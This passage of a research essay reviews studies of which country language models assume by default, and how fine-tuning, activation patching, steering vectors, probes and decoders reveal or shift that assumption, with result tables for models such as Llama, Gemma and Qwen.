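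False claims about a place are different, because the model should not adopt them. *The Culture Within* added a false custom to each prompt, such as the claim that people in Indonesia open presents immediately. The share of answers that followed the documented custom fell to between 16 and 43 per cent, lower than when the prompt named no country. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, no model scored above 7.5 per cent. When the user expressed doubt about the false custom, scores rose to between 43 and 91 per cent.

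Fine-tuning on local customs can make this weakness worse. In the same study, training on ordinary examples that named a country improved answers for countries in the training data by 4.5 to 11.8 points. But the share of answers that resisted a false custom fell from 17 to 6 per cent in the Llama model and from 41 to 15 per cent in the Qwen model. An audit that tested only local knowledge would have shown an improvement.

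Measurements inside the model come last, since they require access to its weights and are the hardest to interpret.

### Does one assumption lie behind many answers?

The world-model hypothesis makes sense only if a model's answers on different subjects share an assumption about place that training could change. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports signs of such an assumption in current models. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how acceptable 150 everyday behaviours are, first for each of 90 named societies and then with no society named. For three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's ratings for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest.

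Those ratings weren't especially close to what Americans said in a survey, where the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, so the default resembles the model's picture of the country more than the country itself. The researchers also found that the models make societies look too similar, with differences less than half as large as the survey's, so the distances behind these rankings are small. Still, 150 ratings that lean the same way are hard to explain as separate habits. An easy way to test the Australian assistant would be to repeat the exercise before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed its assumptions, its unprompted ratings should move towards its own ratings for Australia.

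The explicit–implicit gap is how much more accurately a model answers when a prompt names the country than when it doesn't. It separates what the model knows about a place from what it assumes. In an example from Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, but when the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The gap was smaller in larger models, at 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion one. If fine-tuning closes the gap by improving answers to prompts that don't name the country, the model now selects the right place more often, but if it does so by worsening answers to prompts that do, it has damaged the model's knowledge.

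Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the selection happens. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, or state, for every token. Patching copies a state from one run into another at one layer, then checks how the output changes. In one example, the English prompt asks for a common name "here" and offers George as option 1 and Sergey as option 2, and the model picks George. The Russian version labels the options A and B instead.

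The researchers copied the state of the last token from the Russian run into the English run, one layer at a time. Copying had little effect in the early layers. In the late layers, the model gave the Russian run's answer, including its letter. Between roughly layers 23 and 30 of Gemma 2 9B, it tended to answer 2, which used the English run's numbering but chose Sergey. In those layers, the copied state carried the Russian setting but not the answer itself. The same layers mattered when the prompt named the place explicitly, as in "I live in" followed by a country, and the effect was stronger. The model therefore seems to work out the place in the same layers whether the clue is a language or a named country.

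Steering changes the model's state directly while it writes. The researchers averaged the states for prompts that mentioned a country, subtracted the average for the same prompts without the country, and added the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's state. The table gives the percentage of local answers in four sets of questions. The vector in the third column came only from questions about people's names.

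| Questions | No steering | Steered with the names vector | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 61 | 75 | 91 |
| Cities | 43 | 67 | 100 |
| Culture, written by a language model | 56 | 64 | 79 |
| CulturalBench | 75 | 77 | 86 |

The names vector worked better on cities than on names, which supports the idea of a shared assumption about place. However, the gain on CulturalBench, a published set of culture questions, was only two points. A vector derived from English prompts also worked in other languages, and subtracting it made the answers more American.

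Every question had two options, one of them American, so the vector might only steer the model away from the American one. The researchers found a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures, which weakens this objection. They also averaged the vectors for every culture but one and applied the result to the culture they had left out. When that culture was Turkey, local answers rose from 56 to 68 per cent. The vectors therefore work partly by pushing the model towards the place implied by the prompt, not by supplying facts about Turkey.

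*The Culture Within* found a default in the models' internal state without steering them, by comparing the state just before the answer with and without a country in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, and country names that changed the state more also improved the answers more. The same comparison could also test the Australian assistant. If fine-tuning moved the assumption, naming Australia should now change the state less than naming the United States. If naming the United States still changes it least, fine-tuning probably changed the answers but left the old default in place.

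A third technique is the probe, a small classifier that predicts information from a model's internal state. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* trained a probe to identify which of 22 countries a statement was about, after removing the country names. On Gemma 2 9B it reached a macro-F1 of 53.2 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent by chance. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each country, then averages the countries. A perfect score was impossible because some statements, such as one saying that tea is popular, fit many countries. The labels also overlapped, with England, Scotland and the United Kingdom listed separately.

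The same study looked for defaults by comparing the model's state during open story prompts with an average state for each country. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a state into features that people can often interpret, such as olives and olive oil. The stories were closest to the United States 33.1 per cent of the time and to the United Kingdom 26.9 per cent. The list of countries included none in sub-Saharan Africa, so a story that resembled Nigeria would have been matched to another country.

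Steering made the distribution much more even, lowering its score from 0.333 to about 0.05 on an index where 0 means equal shares. But the researchers steered towards each of the 22 countries in turn, so the even spread mostly shows that steering worked. It doesn't mean that the model would choose evenly without steering.

Judges found the steered stories more faithful to the culture than stories from prompts that named the country in 48 per cent of comparisons, and less faithful in 24 per cent. This result may be inflated because the researchers chose the steering strength for each country so that steering beat the named-country prompts on average scores. For Egypt and Israel, steering without a country in the prompt did worse than naming the country.

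Another technique uses a decoder, a language model that describes another model's state in words. *CulTrace* trained decoders for every layer of three small models, then asked questions about ten named countries. The decoders usually reported the topic first, then a broad region or a wrong country, then the right country. In the Llama model, the right country appeared on average at layer 13 for the United States and layer 22 for Algeria.

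The recurring wrong guess was Japan in the Llama model and the United States in a Gemma model, whichever country the question concerned. This looks like a default that isn't visible in the finished answers. It could also come from the decoder, a language model with its own biases that might output "Japan" whenever the signal is weak. Using the same decoder before and after fine-tuning would at least hold those biases constant.

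### What fine-tuning has changed so far

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's answers about place without being designed to. The researchers trained the base version of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to perform equally well across languages, using 6,000 English instructions and replies that Google Translate had translated into Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They compared three training methods: ordinary fine-tuning on the translations, a method that also pulls the model's internal states for translated sentences closer together, and preference training that rewards replying in the user's language.

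Two tests measured the trade-off. One used general-knowledge questions whose answers are the same everywhere. The other used questions about everyday life in a particular country without naming it, so the language was the only clue. Every method raised general-knowledge scores, by 0.9 to 2.3 points on average, and lowered scores on the local questions, by 3.4 points for preference training. About 40 per cent of the local questions included an answer associated with the United States or the United Kingdom, and all three kinds of training made the models choose it more often.

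A translated reply teaches the model to give Korean and English users the same answer. That helps with the percentage of water in the human body but hurts with the emergency number, the paper's own example. The local questions weren't in the training data, so the effect spread beyond it. The model may now assume the United States more often, or it may only have stopped treating Korean as a clue that the user is in Korea. Either change would produce more American answers in this test. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish the two, but the Christmas story might.

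Studies that deliberately fine-tune on one culture have found less of the intended transfer. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an existing model, for each of ten cultures. They used answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire with items such as how important family is in your life. They then tested every adapter on a different task, deciding whether texts from each of the ten cultures were offensive. If each adapter had learned its own culture's outlook, the Korean one should have done best on Korean texts and the Turkish one on Turkish texts.

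That pattern was barely visible in the Llama model. On average, an adapter's score on its own culture was 0.76 times the best adapter's score. All ten adapters improved the results on the Spanish texts. For the base version of the Llama model, training raised the average score from 23.8 to 27.2, but much of the gain seems to have come from following instructions better, as the share of unusable replies fell from 20 to 15 per cent. A control model is used to detect this kind of general improvement.

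A high score on this measure proves little without the table of results for every pair. Ten identical adapters would score 1.0, because each would tie with the best, so the Qwen model's 0.92 is weak evidence of specialisation on its own. A low score is good evidence against specialisation. Adding short stories about social situations to the survey data raised the Llama score to 0.89, which fits the finding that the effects of training on varied documents spread further than those of training on bare answers.

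In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned models to predict how a person described in a short profile, including their country, would answer the World Values Survey. Ziaei trained them on 15 questions from 12 countries and tested them on six other questions. Accuracy on those six rose by 8 points for Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and by almost 15 for a smaller Qwen model.

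Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time. The Qwen model reached 53 per cent, so its whole gain could come from learning to give typical answers. Only Tulu, at 57.9 per cent, clearly beat that baseline, but its predictions were half as spread out as the real answers, and for Nigeria only 11 per cent as spread out. A model can therefore become more accurate about a country on average while its predictions barely differ from person to person. The profiles named the country, so these results don't measure which country a model assumes when none is given.

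*The Culture Within* gives enough detail to calculate a transfer ratio. The researchers left eight countries out of the training data, then tested on new situations from both the included and the excluded countries. The second type of training added examples in which the model corrects a false claim about a custom. The table gives the gain in points for the included countries, the gain for the eight excluded ones, and the ratio of the two.

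| Model | Ordinary training, country named | Ratio | Training with corrections, false custom in the prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8, 6.8 | 0.58 | 68.1, 68.8 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0, 8.0 | 0.80 | 70.8, 72.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4.5, 3.6 | 0.80 | 51.6, 46.1 | 0.89 |

The ratios are high, but the models can't have learned the customs of countries that weren't in the data. They must have learned something more general, such as how to write advice that the judge models accept, or to distrust claims that conflict with what they know. A high transfer ratio shows that a change is broad, but not what the model learned. An Australian assistant that moved from 15 to 80 per cent local answers on held-out topics might have learned to assume Australia, or just to avoid American answers. Only a count of the Australian answers would distinguish the two.

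Other training results suggest that fine-tuning has wide effects. The defaults that Dierking and colleagues trained into models also appeared on held-out topics. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which studied character traits, found that how far a trait spreads often has a simple relationship to how well the model learned the trained topic. Two common ways of restraining fine-tuning left that relationship mostly unchanged, so less spread generally meant less learning. If geographic defaults spread the way traits do, a developer can't easily use gentler training to change the emergency number without also changing the Christmas stories.

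None of these studies trained a model on one country's facts without naming the country and then checked how it handled seasons, houses and stories. The results for surveys and customs suggest that fine-tuning makes narrow or generic changes, while those for translated chat and cultural values suggest broad ones. The training data may explain the difference, since survey answers are short and share one format, while chat covers many subjects. This would fit what Slocum and colleagues found about varied documents, but the studies also differ in their models and tests.

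They don't cover image generators either, where the same experiment would be easy to judge by eye. A developer could train an adapter on photographs of Australian houses captioned only "a house", then ask for a kitchen, a school bus and a street. Cars on the left side of the road would suggest that the assumption had spread beyond houses. The control would be an adapter trained on the same number of photographs of houses from around the world.

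### What probes and steering leave open

If a probe can read a country from a model's internal state, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it. Statements about olive oil, for example, contain words that point to Greece or Italy, and a probe on the earliest layers may do little more than recognise those words. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, the probe scored above 30 per cent at every layer, including the earliest. *The Culture Within* included a control for a different probe, which predicted whether a model would resist a false custom. A second classifier that saw only the words of the prompt did clearly worse, so the probe was reading something that the model had computed.

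Slocum and colleagues showed that a probe's results can differ sharply from a model's behaviour. Probes they trained to tell true statements from false ones classed most implanted falsehoods as true, whether the model had learned them from documents or from a system prompt. Yet the models with the system prompt abandoned the same falsehoods when challenged. A stricter probe, designed to detect any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, identified most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages and the probe may have responded to that. So a probe finding that the Australian assistant represents "the user is in Australia" like a fact would be weak evidence of how the assistant will behave in a long conversation.

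Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes the output, but it shows what a model can do when someone alters its activations, and fine-tuning may work through other parts of the model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that steering brought out unsafe behaviour most strongly in the middle layers, but that this didn't explain why the behaviour spread further when fine-tuning changed some layers rather than others. The layers where Veselovsky and colleagues could switch a model's answer from George to Sergey are therefore not necessarily the ones a developer should train.

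Failure to reverse a change by steering is even weaker evidence of what fine-tuning did to a model's knowledge. Han and colleagues steered their trained models with two vectors, one towards English and one towards local answers. The models then chose fewer answers associated with the United States or the United Kingdom, but still more than the model had chosen before training. The researchers conclude that some cultural nuance is permanently lost. However, they derived their local vector from 100 questions and applied it at a single layer, so a better vector might reverse more of the change. Asking the same questions with the country named would be a more direct check, because a model that still answers them correctly hasn't lost the knowledge.

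*The Culture Within* found one case in which a model's knowledge survived a change in its answers. The researchers took situations that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly when the prompt named only the country. When they added a false custom to the prompt, the model answered 25.5 per cent of them correctly. When they also stopped it from reading the words of the false custom while it wrote its answer, the figure rose to 88.9 per cent. This suggests that the model had kept the right answers even when it followed the false claim. The surface hypothesis is that fine-tuning also changes a model's output while leaving its knowledge the same, though here the change came from the prompt.

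The word "belief" may also imply that a model is more consistent than it is. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. An assistant might likewise give Australian phone numbers but base its planting advice on American seasons, and still correctly explain how the two countries' seasons differ when asked. Its results are therefore easier to interpret task by task than as a single measure of which country it assumes.
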